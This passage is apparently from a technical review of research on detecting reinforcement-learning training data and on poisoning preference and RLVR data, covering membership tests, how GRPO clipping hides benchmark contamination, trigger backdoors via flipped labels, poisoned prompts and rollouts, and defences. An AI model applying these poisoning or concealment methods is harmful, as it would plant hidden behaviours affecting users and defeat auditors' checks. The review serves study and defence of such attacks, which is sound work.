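Two smaller experiments suggest that detection doesn't require 60 passes. Liu and colleagues trained models for two passes on instruction-following and on tool use, where the model has to call a function with the right arguments. The AUC was about 0.7 in both, and in the tool-use experiment the test detected about 23% of training prompts at the strict threshold. These runs used batches of 32 prompts instead of 512, so a pass over the same number of prompts took 16 times as many batches. The number of passes alone is therefore a poor guide to how much a run has trained on each prompt.

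The test also requires token probabilities from both the released model and the checkpoint just before RLVR, or something close to it, and many developers don't release that checkpoint. Results were mixed when the test used only the text of the responses, and paraphrasing the responses with another model lowered the AUC for the 3B GRPO model from 0.71 to 0.55.

The classifier also needs labelled prompts. In the main experiments, it learned from known training prompts drawn from the same source as the ones it would judge. A real auditor would have to train a similar model and hope that the classifier transfers. Transfer worked fairly well between the 3B and 7B models, but much less well between GRPO and DAPO, especially at the strict threshold. It also worked better from problems with a weak signal to problems with a strong one than the other way round, though this result comes from a single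 substitute model.

The false alarms are mostly easy prompts. The original model already does well on them, and training on other problems raises its success rates further, so they look like those of training prompts. The token probabilities for these easy prompts shift much less, but the classifier often gives success rates more weight. Even a high score on easy prompts would therefore be weak evidence that they were used in training.

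### Tests that need only the trained model

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training for Large Language Models*, avoid both the earlier checkpoint and the labelled prompts. Their test, Self-Critique, checks whether the model can depart from its usual solution. The model answers a question by always choosing its most likely token. It then sees that answer and receives an instruction to solve the problem in a different way. For each token of both answers, the tester computes the entropy of the model's prediction, which is high where the model was undecided. The score is

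$$\cos(E_1, E_2)\times\frac{\min(|E_1|,|E_2|)}{\max(|E_1|,|E_2|)}$$

where $E_1$ and $E_2$ are the two lists of entropies, with the shorter one padded with zeros for the cosine. A high score suggests that the model has settled on one route. The first answer is essential: when Tao and colleagues simply asked for an unusual solution, without showing the model its first one, the test fell to near chance.

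They also built a benchmark, RL-MIA, by planting known test questions in reinforcement learning datasets. They mixed half of the problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME papers into a set of 46,000 maths problems, and two kinds of logic puzzle into smaller sets. Each planted question appears only two or three times, which is much closer to normal practice than 60 passes. Self-Critique averaged an AUC of 0.70 on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.64 on DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct, while most of the older tests were near 0.5.

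Those averages come from very small samples. Each AIME test has 15 planted problems and 15 others, so the 95% interval for an AUC of 0.72 is about 0.54 to 0.90, using a standard approximation. For one kind of logic puzzle, with 50 of each, Tao and colleagues report an interval of 0.56 to 0.76 on the Qwen model.

In another experiment, they added half of the GSM8K test set to the PPO training data for a small Qwen model. Self-Critique scored only 0.59 overall, but 0.88 on the tenth of the problems with the weakest signs of having appeared in pretraining. Its score did not rise on random subsets of the same size. The model may already have been able to solve the problems it had seen in pretraining, which would make this the same effect that Liu and colleagues found with mastered prompts.

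Tao and colleagues also tested Self-Critique on models trained on the preference dataset UltraFeedback. It scored 0.62 after both PPO and DPO, even though Feng and colleagues had found a wide gap between the two training methods when they tested the stored responses. The trace a prompt leaves in the model's own answers apparently doesn't depend on whether the loss contains a stored response.

Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, test for the same narrowing more directly. They sample 32 responses to a prompt and measure the edit distance from each response to its nearest neighbour, divided by the length of the longer of the two. The score is the average of the ten smallest distances, and a low score suggests that the model was trained on the prompt. The tester needs only the text of the responses.

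To see how responses become more alike, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on the DAPO dataset for about six passes and counted three-word fragments of mathematical reasoning that recurred in at least half of the responses to a prompt. Between steps 50 and 200, the count rose from 856 to 4,673 on training prompts and from 840 to 3,476 on prompts not used in training. The second rise was about 70% as large as the first. Reinforcement learning makes a model's reasoning more uniform in general, and the test depends on the smaller part of this effect that is specific to the training prompts.

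Across eight models, their test averaged an AUC of 0.70. They compared it with Self-Critique and with a test based on perplexity, a measure of how unexpected the model finds its own responses:

| Model and data | Convergence | Perplexity | Self-Critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| JustRL-DeepSeek-1.5B | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
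| SimpleRL-32B | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek-Math, first puzzle type | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, first puzzle type | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek-Math, second puzzle type | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, second puzzle type | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.49 |

The results for the released models, in the first four rows, are hard to interpret because the used prompts came from each model's training data, while the unused ones came from other sources, mostly recent or difficult competitions. Hard problems tend to have longer and more varied solutions, which would raise the edit distances even if training had no effect. The perplexity results support this suspicion, averaging 0.67 on the released models but only 0.53 on the puzzles, where used and unused items are of the same kind. The puzzle results, which average 0.68 for the convergence test, are therefore better evidence.

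The results in the last column cast doubt on Self-Critique. Tao and colleagues reported 0.63 to 0.67 on the same two kinds of puzzle and two base models, but Zhang and colleagues got 0.43 to 0.54 after retraining the models. Either the method is sensitive to details of the training run or the original samples were too small to establish the effect.

When Zhang and colleagues reworded the training prompts of the DAPO model, the AUC of the convergence test fell only from 0.72 to 0.71. If the signal comes from training, it depends on the problem rather than its exact wording, and a model could show it without being able to recite the prompt. But the signal could also come from a difference in difficulty between the two groups of problems, which rewording would not remove.

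Gwak, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *LaRA*, use the model's internal representations instead. They write several questions similar to the one being tested and blank out key information in all of them, including the original. Then they measure how far this moves the representation of the original question compared with the others, in which direction it moves, and how much the representation varies when the blanked question is reworded. They average these measurements over all layers. They expect the representation of a memorized question to change a lot when key information is removed but very little when the wording changes.

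On three released models, the AUC was 0.80, 0.63 and 0.54. Each figure compares 30 training problems with 30 problems from AIME 2026, a sample so small that 0.54 can't be distinguished from chance. A difference between the sources could again explain part of the two higher figures. Gwak and colleagues then trained two of the models further on data that included the same 30 training problems. One AUC rose from 0.63 to 0.70 over two passes. The other went from 0.80 to 0.72 and back to 0.81, which isn't what one would expect from a measure of how much a model has trained on a problem.

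So far, the evidence that prompts can be detected without the earlier checkpoint is much weaker than the evidence from Liu and colleagues. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) is similarly discouraging about contamination tests in general. None of the methods could reliably identify which part of a benchmark the developers had trained on in instruction-tuned models that had been through several stages of post-training.

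### How reinforcement learning can hide earlier contamination

A developer who wanted to cheat on a benchmark would gain little by putting the questions into reinforcement learning alone. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, tried this with half of the questions from six benchmarks. After clean SFT and a short GRPO run, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 39.7% with the benchmark questions in the GRPO data and 40.5% without them. Imitation was far more effective, raising the average from 38.4% to 47.2% when the SFT data included the questions with solutions from a stronger model.

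At that point, tests could still detect the contamination. A test that compares the model with a reference model had an AUC of 0.89, and three likelihood tests that use no reference model averaged 0.73. After Wang and colleagues applied 64 steps of GRPO on clean data, these AUCs fell to 0.80 and 0.58. The model still scored about 5 points higher than one trained with clean SFT and then the same kind of GRPO. After 156 steps, the tests without a reference model were close to chance.

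Wang and colleagues trace the drop in detectability to the clipping rule in PPO and GRPO. GRPO lowered the AUC of the loss test from 0.75 to 0.61 with clipping, but only to 0.73 without it. When they trained the model on its own correct answers instead, adding clipping and the reweighting that goes with it had the same effect. Forgetting doesn't explain the drop, since the model's scores stayed high. Nor does more training on clean data alone, since four further passes of clean SFT didn't hide the contamination.

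The proposed explanation is that correct answers vary more on questions the model didn't see in SFT, and some are very unlikely under the model. Clipping limits the influence of the most unlikely ones, so the update depends mainly on ordinary correct answers. The model then becomes more confident on the unseen questions, until they look like the contaminated ones. The proof assumes that reinforcement learning trains on both groups of questions, but the concealment also appeared when it trained on neither, so the ablation is better evidence for the role of clipping than the theory is.

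Supervised imitation can escape detection even when no reinforcement learning follows it. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned finished reasoning models on benchmark questions with worked solutions, one model's average score rose from 48.4% to 60.1%, yet most membership tests performed near chance. The model had also become more confident on similar questions it hadn't seen. The testers had only the questions and final answers, because developers rarely publish the reasoning they train on, and a fixed target text helps a membership test much less if the tester doesn't have it.

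## What this means for poisoned preference data

The imprints described so far were mostly side effects of training. In data poisoning, someone plants examples or labels to change how the trained model behaves. Preference data is easy to poison because companies collect it from hired annotators and from users who rate answers. In a public dataset that several poisoning studies use, the same person wrote each prompt and judged the two responses to it.

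Pappu and colleagues found that RLHF almost never makes a language model reproduce text from the reward model's data. If so little passes from that data to the language model, poisoned labels plausibly have little effect too. The reward model averages over tens of thousands of judgments. Annotators often disagree, so a usable reward model already tolerates many contradictory labels, and a few hundred bad ones should make little difference. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, suggest that this tolerance for noise explains the resistance to poisoning they measured.

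A poisoner can succeed by teaching the reward model a simple rule, such as "answers that mention this brand are better", without conveying a specific text. Developers train reward models to learn this kind of rule from examples. Picking one feature out of a million takes about 20 bits, and 200 binary labels can carry up to 200 bits, so such a rule fits well within the limit on information from judgments.

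### Two hundred flipped labels

Suppose a dataset has 40,000 preference pairs, and in 1,000 of them exactly one response mentions a certain brand. Honest annotators don't care about the brand, so the response that mentions it wins 500 times. Let $b$ be the score that the reward model adds for a mention. If the responses are otherwise equally good, the reward model's loss is lowest when

$$\sigma(b) = \frac{\text{wins}}{\text{wins}+\text{losses}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad b = \ln\frac{\text{wins}}{\text{losses}}$$

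With honest labels, $b$ is zero. An attacker who flips 200 of the brand's 500 losses raises $b$ to $\ln(700/300) \approx 0.85$. If 200 flips instead fall at random across the whole dataset, only about five land on pairs with the brand, and these partly cancel.

| Labels | Brand wins, of 1,000 | Score for the brand | Score for a quality that honest annotators prefer 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
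| Honest | 500 | 0 | 1.39 |
| 200 random flips | about 502 | about 0.01 | 1.37 |
| 200 flips in favour of the brand | 700 | 0.85 | about 1.39 |

Random flips slightly weaken everything the reward model learns. If a share $f$ of the labels flip at random, every preference's distance from an even split is multiplied by $1-2f$, which is 0.99 here. Consistent flips teach the model a new preference and barely change the others.

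The same arithmetic applies to DPO, where flipping a pair changes the update by $\beta(g^+ - g^-)$. The sum of 200 such vectors of equal length is 200 times as long as one of them if they all point the same way, but only about $\sqrt{200}$, or 14, times as long if they point in random directions.

In RLHF, the language model still has to learn from the score. Rafailov and colleagues' formula for the ideal model implies that a bonus of 0.85 multiplies the odds of mentioning the brand by about 5 if the KL weight is 0.5, and by about 4,800 if it is 0.1. The bonus from random flips raises the odds by less than 10% even at a KL weight of 0.1. Real training may fall far short of this, because the reward can only reinforce mentions that occur in rollouts. If the model mentions the brand once in 10,000 rollouts, a run with 40,000 rollouts will contain only about four mentions to reinforce.

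Many attacks tie the planted rule to a trigger, a feature of the prompt that the attacker can include later. This creates a backdoor, so the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. Honest data also contains hardly any pairs with the trigger, so almost none of it contradicts the rule, whereas in the example 300 labels still counted against the brand.

### From the reward model to the language model

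Rando and Tramèr did the early work on carrying a backdoor through the whole RLHF process. They used Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and about 42,500 response pairs that annotators had judged for harmlessness. In the poisoned pairs, the prompt contained a trigger and the label favoured the more harmful response. The table shows how often the 7B reward model scored the harmless response higher, and whether a backdoor emerged in the language model after one pass of PPO.

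| Poisoned share | Poisoned pairs | Accuracy with the trigger | Accuracy without it | Backdoor after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 73% | 73% | No |
| 1% | about 425 | 42% | 75% | No |
| 4% | about 1,700 | 30% | 74% | No |
| 5% | about 2,130 | 28% | 74% | Yes |
| 10% | about 4,250 | 27% | 74% | Yes, stronger |

Even 212 poisoned pairs, 0.5% of the data, cut the reward model's accuracy on prompts with the trigger to about 42%. Its accuracy on ordinary prompts didn't fall, so a routine check would have missed the change. Getting the backdoor into the language model took ten times as many pairs, and the larger model was no harder to poison.

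The reward model's accuracy doesn't explain why PPO resisted the poison at 4%, since accuracy was nearly as low at 4% as at 5%. As the share of poison rises, the reward model also becomes more confident in its wrong rankings, so harmful responses earn a larger bonus. The language model trains on more prompts containing the trigger too, because Rando and Tramèr reuse the reward model's prompts for PPO. If developers used separate prompts for PPO, the trigger might never appear in that stage. The 5% figure therefore depends on the attacker's access to PPO prompts as well as to labels.

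Poisoning 3% of the preference data was enough to install a backdoor when PPO ran for two passes, though this backdoor was weaker than the one at 5%. It was also enough when the poison covered a single harmful topic, but that backdoor had limited effect on other topics.

SFT on the same poisoned data did not make the models harmful on new prompts, while PPO did. A reward model can extend the planted preference to responses that aren't in the dataset, so the backdoor can spread beyond the poisoned examples. However, the models had already gone through SFT on the poisoned responses before PPO. Rando and Tramèr included those responses in SFT for simplicity and say that the attack also works with clean SFT data.

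### DPO and PPO at the same share of poison

In the best-known comparison of DPO and PPO, *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) report that an attacker needs to poison as little as 0.5% of the preference pairs for DPO, but at least 4% for PPO. The 0.5% figure applies only when the attacker uses a cleanly trained copy of the model to pick the pairs, whereas the PPO figure comes from Rando and Tramèr, who chose pairs at random.

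The fairer comparison is in the same study. GPT-4 rated the responses of backdoored Llama 2 7B models for harm, from 1 to 5, after five passes of DPO:

| Poisoned share | Random pairs | Picked pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 4.32 |

When the poisoned pairs were chosen at random, poisoning 0.5% of the preference data had no more effect than poisoning 0.1%. Pathmanathan and colleagues note that DPO needed about 4–5% for the attack to work, roughly the same as PPO.

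Choosing which pairs to poison helped much less against PPO. When Rando and Tramèr poisoned the conversations with the largest difference in harm, the effect on the reward model was similar to that of random poisoning. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that PPO's two-stage process protects it from efficient attacks. That may be right, but they leave finding the most influential pairs for PPO to future work, so the protection could partly reflect a weaker attack.

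Picking pairs for DPO also requires a good stand-in for the target model. The top 0.5% of pairs for Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B overlapped by 22%, while those for Llama 2 7B overlapped very little with either. *DPOison-VL* (2026) found a similar benefit from selection in models that handle images and text. The best-ranked poison brought the target preference margin close to zero after two passes, random poison lowered it less, and the worst-ranked poison left it much higher.

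Attacks without a trigger need far more poisoned data. Pathmanathan and colleagues found that flipping the labels on a selected 25% of pairs did about as much harm as flipping 50% at random. Flipping 50% at random erases the preference signal, because the factor $1-2f$ is then zero. An attacker is unlikely to control that much of a dataset.

Theoretical work hasn't yet established the ranking. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) compares how susceptible RLHF and DPO are to added preference pairs, but only for linear and log-linear models, and states that it is unclear whether the attacks are feasible in general. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) analyses flipped labels only for DPO and under a similar restriction.

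The results suggest that DPO is easier to poison than RLHF when the attacker can tailor the preference pairs to the model, but they don't support that ranking when the pairs are random. This is much weaker than the ranking Feng and colleagues found for stored text.

### Differences between models and losses

Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonBench*, show why small differences between studies deserve little weight. They trained 22 models, mainly with DPO, on data in which 3% of the pairs favoured responses mentioning a target name. With the trigger present, the share of responses containing the name rose by 82 percentage points for Qwen1.5-14B, averaged over four targets, but by less than 1 point for Yi-1.5-9B. Larger models weren't reliably safer. In the Qwen2.5 family, the increase was 8 points at 0.5 billion parameters, 78 at 14 billion and 54 at 32 billion.

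The choice of trigger mattered as much as the choice of model. For Llama-3-8B and one target name, the increase was 5 points with one trigger and 97 with another, with nothing else changed. A gap between 0.5% and 4% in studies with different models and triggers could easily come from the set-up.

Fu and colleagues also found that the logarithm of a name's frequency rises nearly linearly with the share of poison. By their fit for one name in Llama-3-8B, each extra percentage point multiplies the mentions by about four, but 0.1% raises them only from about 6 to 7 per 10,000 responses. The first bit of poison therefore does very little, although Fu and colleagues conclude that even a minimal amount can change a model substantially.

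They then compared losses on Llama-2-7B, this time with poison that lowered the quality of the responses:

| Loss | Attack success |
|---|---|
| DPO | 30.0 |
| rDPO | 28.6 |
| SLiC-HF | 28.4 |
| SimPO | 27.6 |
| IPO | 22.7 |

IPO resisted poisoning best, and Fu and colleagues suggest that it overfits less than DPO. But in Pappu and colleagues' experiment, IPO reproduced about as many lines of code as SFT, so how much training text a method reproduces is a poor guide to how readily it learns a poisoned preference. The comparison doesn't include PPO.

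### Votes from ordinary users

An annotator who edits responses has more power than a user who can only rate them. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested what users can do when they choose the prompts and vote on answers written entirely by the model. The experiments used KTO, which trains directly on responses that people have marked as good or bad, plus one test with DPO. They involved no reward model or policy gradient, although the paper's subtitle refers to RLHF. The main model was Zephyr-7B.

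| Goal and type of question | Poisoned examples | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| False fact about an invented animal, two options | 200 of 2,000 | 5% | 65% |
| False financial news, two options | 200 of 2,000 | 34% | 81% |
| False financial news, two options | 100 alongside 10,000 clean | 34% | 73% |
| Insecure code, open-ended | 200 of 2,000 | not stated | 60% |
| False claims, open-ended | 5,000 of 10,000 | not stated | 16% |

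The votes clearly changed which of two statements the model preferred, a test where guessing would give 50%, but they hardly changed what it stated unprompted. In runs with up to 5,000 examples, up to 40% of them poisoned, the model answered open questions about the false claims from its earlier knowledge. Insecure code was easier to encourage, probably because models already write it sometimes.

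When Hillel and colleagues also let the attacker supply the response text, the model repeated the false claims in 93% of open-ended answers. The contrast between the two set-ups fits the view that training on a stored target text imprints claims that votes can't. But the prompts differed between the set-ups, so the text may not account for the whole difference. The attacker's prompts also influenced what the model wrote, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of votes.

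With DPO, the same attack produced the poisoned choice in 11% of multiple-choice questions and 5% of open-ended ones. Hillel and colleagues describe these rates as comparable to KTO's, but KTO's 65% is far higher than DPO's 11%. Their results show that feedback can be dangerous, but not that DPO is especially easy to poison.

### Whether the number or the share matters

A hundred poisoned examples were still effective among 10,000 clean ones, which suggests that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. The strongest evidence for this comes from pretraining and SFT. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes work by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and others. The researchers pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and planted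 a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish.

At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant the backdoor, while 100 were too few. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its tokens. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger produced a similar pattern. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed.

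This makes sense if clean data rarely contains the trigger, because adding more of it then gives the model little that contradicts the planted rule. Hillel and colleagues offer a similar explanation for preference training, where they think the clean examples push the weights in mostly unrelated directions.

Nobody seems to have run this test on RLHF. Rando and Tramèr kept the dataset the same size, so the number of poisoned pairs rose with their share. They infer from the two-pass run that the share matters more than the number. Two passes at 3% exposed the language model to about 2,550 poisoned prompts, compared with 2,130 in one pass at 5%, yet the backdoor was weaker. But the reward model had also learned from fewer poisoned pairs at 3%, which could explain the weaker backdoor instead.

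How much protection RLHF gives depends heavily on whether an attack needs a fixed share of the preference pairs or a fixed number. If it needs 5% of the pairs, an attacker would have to poison 50,000 in a dataset of a million. If it needs a fixed number, the 2,130 pairs that were enough here would make up only about 0.2% of that dataset.

Souly and colleagues' results also complicate the claim that SFT backdoors don't generalize, because their fine-tuned models complied with harmful requests that weren't in the training data. One likely reason is that their poisoned examples contained clearly harmful answers, while Rando and Tramèr's contained the worse of two responses, which may have been only slightly worse.

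### Poisoned prompts, answer keys and rollouts in RLVR

RLVR has no preference labels to flip, so *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) calls GRPO "essentially robust to preference data poisoning by construction." The protection comes from the checker rather than from GRPO, which can also use a learned reward model. RLVR still uses prompts and answer keys, and either can come from outside sources.

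Poisoned prompts alone can be enough to implant a backdoor. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) added 200 poisoned prompts to training sets of 8,000 to 13,000 problems in maths, science or programming, and left the checker untouched. They counted an attack as successful if any of eight responses was harmful, so the rate for a single response would be lower. With the trigger, the success rate against Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 14% to 67% after maths training, compared with 16% after the same training without poison. Across five models and three subjects, the rate for poisoned models reached 60–76%. Without the trigger, their safety scores stayed within a point of those of cleanly trained models.

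Changing the amount of clean data made little difference here either. The result fits the earlier point that the limit on reward information doesn't apply to prompts. The checker gave only correct verdicts on the answers, but the model still learned a harmful behaviour from the context in which it earned its rewards.

Guo and colleagues also found that SFT with about 50 poisoned examples matched RLVR with 200, and that RLHF produced the weakest backdoors. But on agent and coding tasks unlike the training data, the RLVR backdoor succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 39% for SFT with 200 examples. Rando and Tramèr likewise found that backdoors generalize better with reinforcement learning than with imitation. The ranking is only rough, because each method faced a different attack and the models trained on the poisoned data alone. The comparison did not include DPO.

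Wrong answer keys do a different kind of damage. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes replacing correct keys with the model's most frequent wrong answer. This is a demanding test because the model will often be rewarded for giving that answer. With up to 30% of the keys wrong, test scores in most settings stayed close to those from clean training. Llama learned the wrong answers to MATH problems almost as fast as the right ones.

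The brand example also applies to whole problems. A wrong answer key consistently rewards one mistake on its problem, so the model can learn that mistake. But the mistakes on different problems have little in common, so the model doesn't learn a general rule from them that would affect new problems.

Larger amounts of noise still hurt performance. According to *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), models trained on noisy labels did clearly worse than those trained on clean ones and showed signs of collapse on AIME after 400 steps. Five newer algorithms were no more robust than plain GRPO, including when half the labels were wrong.

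The checker can also make mistakes. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models these with two error rates, one for wrong answers that pass and one for right answers that fail. If the errors are random, the average reward for a right answer exceeds the average for a wrong one by

$$1 - (\text{share of wrong answers that pass}) - (\text{share of right answers that fail})$$

With error rates of 10% and 20%, the gap falls from 1 to 0.7. The smaller gap slows learning but still favours right answers. An attacker gains more from errors that always favour the same behaviour.

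An attacker can also poison rollouts when a developer has outside computers generate them. *Hail to the Thief* (2025) shows that a poisoned rollout with a correct answer can teach the model unwanted text, because GRPO gives every token in the rollout the same advantage. In that set-up the attacker writes the training text, as in SFT poisoning, so the model loses the usual protection of learning only from its own writing.

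No study compares these attacks at equal strength. So far, prompts look like the most serious weakness in centralized RLVR, since a small number of them gave an attacker control over the model's behaviour. Wrong answer keys mostly made models worse at their task.

### Defences and the attacks they answer

Each of the main defences suits a particular kind of attack:

| Defence | What it should stop | Weak point |
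|---|---|---|
| A loss that corrects for random label errors | Scattered mistakes and disagreement | Flips that agree with one another |
| A loss built for a limited number of chosen flips | Deliberate flipping | More flips than the limit allows, or edited text |
| Removing unusual pairs | Poison that stands out | Poison that the model fits easily |
| Limiting each contributor's labels | One person with many labels | Many accounts working together |

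rDPO is a loss of the first type. It assumes that each label is wrong with probability $f$ and uses

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-f)\,\mathcal{L}(o^+,o^-) - f\,\mathcal{L}(o^-,o^+)}{1-2f}$$

where $\mathcal{L}(o^+,o^-)$ is the DPO loss with the label as stored and $\mathcal{L}(o^-,o^+)$ is the loss with it reversed. If the errors really are random, they cancel on average and leave the DPO loss on the true labels.

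rDPO's correction fails against consistent flips because every label in the poisoned group is wrong. When the margin is zero, as at the start of training, rDPO pushes the model towards the stored label $1/(1-2f)$ times as hard as DPO does, where $f$ is the error rate the developer assumes. If that rate is 5%, rDPO pushes 11% harder, including on the poisoned pairs. This is consistent with Fu and colleagues' comparison, in which rDPO lowered attack success only slightly, from 30.0 to 28.6.

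*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) identifies this gap and proposes versions of DPO that allow for a limited number of deliberately chosen label flips. These versions address the right kind of attack, but only on labels, so they don't cover an attacker who edits a response or adds a trigger to the prompt.

Poison that follows a consistent rule is also hard to filter out. Pathmanathan and colleagues tried removing the 10% of pairs with the highest loss, which missed most of the poison. Labels have a high loss when they contradict what the model has learned, and the model soon learns a consistent rule, so labels that follow it no longer stand out. Removing the pairs with the lowest loss caught about 60% of the poisoned pairs that were chosen using the model's scores, but few of those chosen at random, and it would also discard many easy, unpoisoned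 pairs. Filters based on the model's internal representations and on gradients didn't separate the poison well either.

Repairing a poisoned model after training worked better for SFT than for RLVR. Two defences designed for backdoors cut the success rate of Guo and colleagues' SFT attack from about 79% to 24–29%, but they cut the RLVR attack's success rate only from about 69% to 57–61%. Poisoned RLVR data may be easier to catch before training, since the attack needs much longer triggers. In pretraining, Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor, at a rate that varied with how they had planted it.

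Limits on each contributor's influence have had little direct testing on preference data, but they could force an attacker to use more accounts. If each account may supply at most 20 labels, 212 poisoned pairs require 11 accounts and 2,130 require 107. Getting that many accounts would be hard where annotators are vetted, but easy on a service where anyone can open one.

Differential privacy can set a similar limit mathematically, provided it covers all of a contributor's labels together. A guarantee for single labels weakens quickly when an attacker controls many. With 200 labels, the factor $e^{\epsilon}$ becomes $e^{200\epsilon}$, which at $\epsilon = 1$ is about $10^{87}$, too large to be a useful limit. Keeping the combined factor to $e$ would require an $\epsilon$ of 0.005 per label, and the noise needed for that could also obscure the honest preferences.
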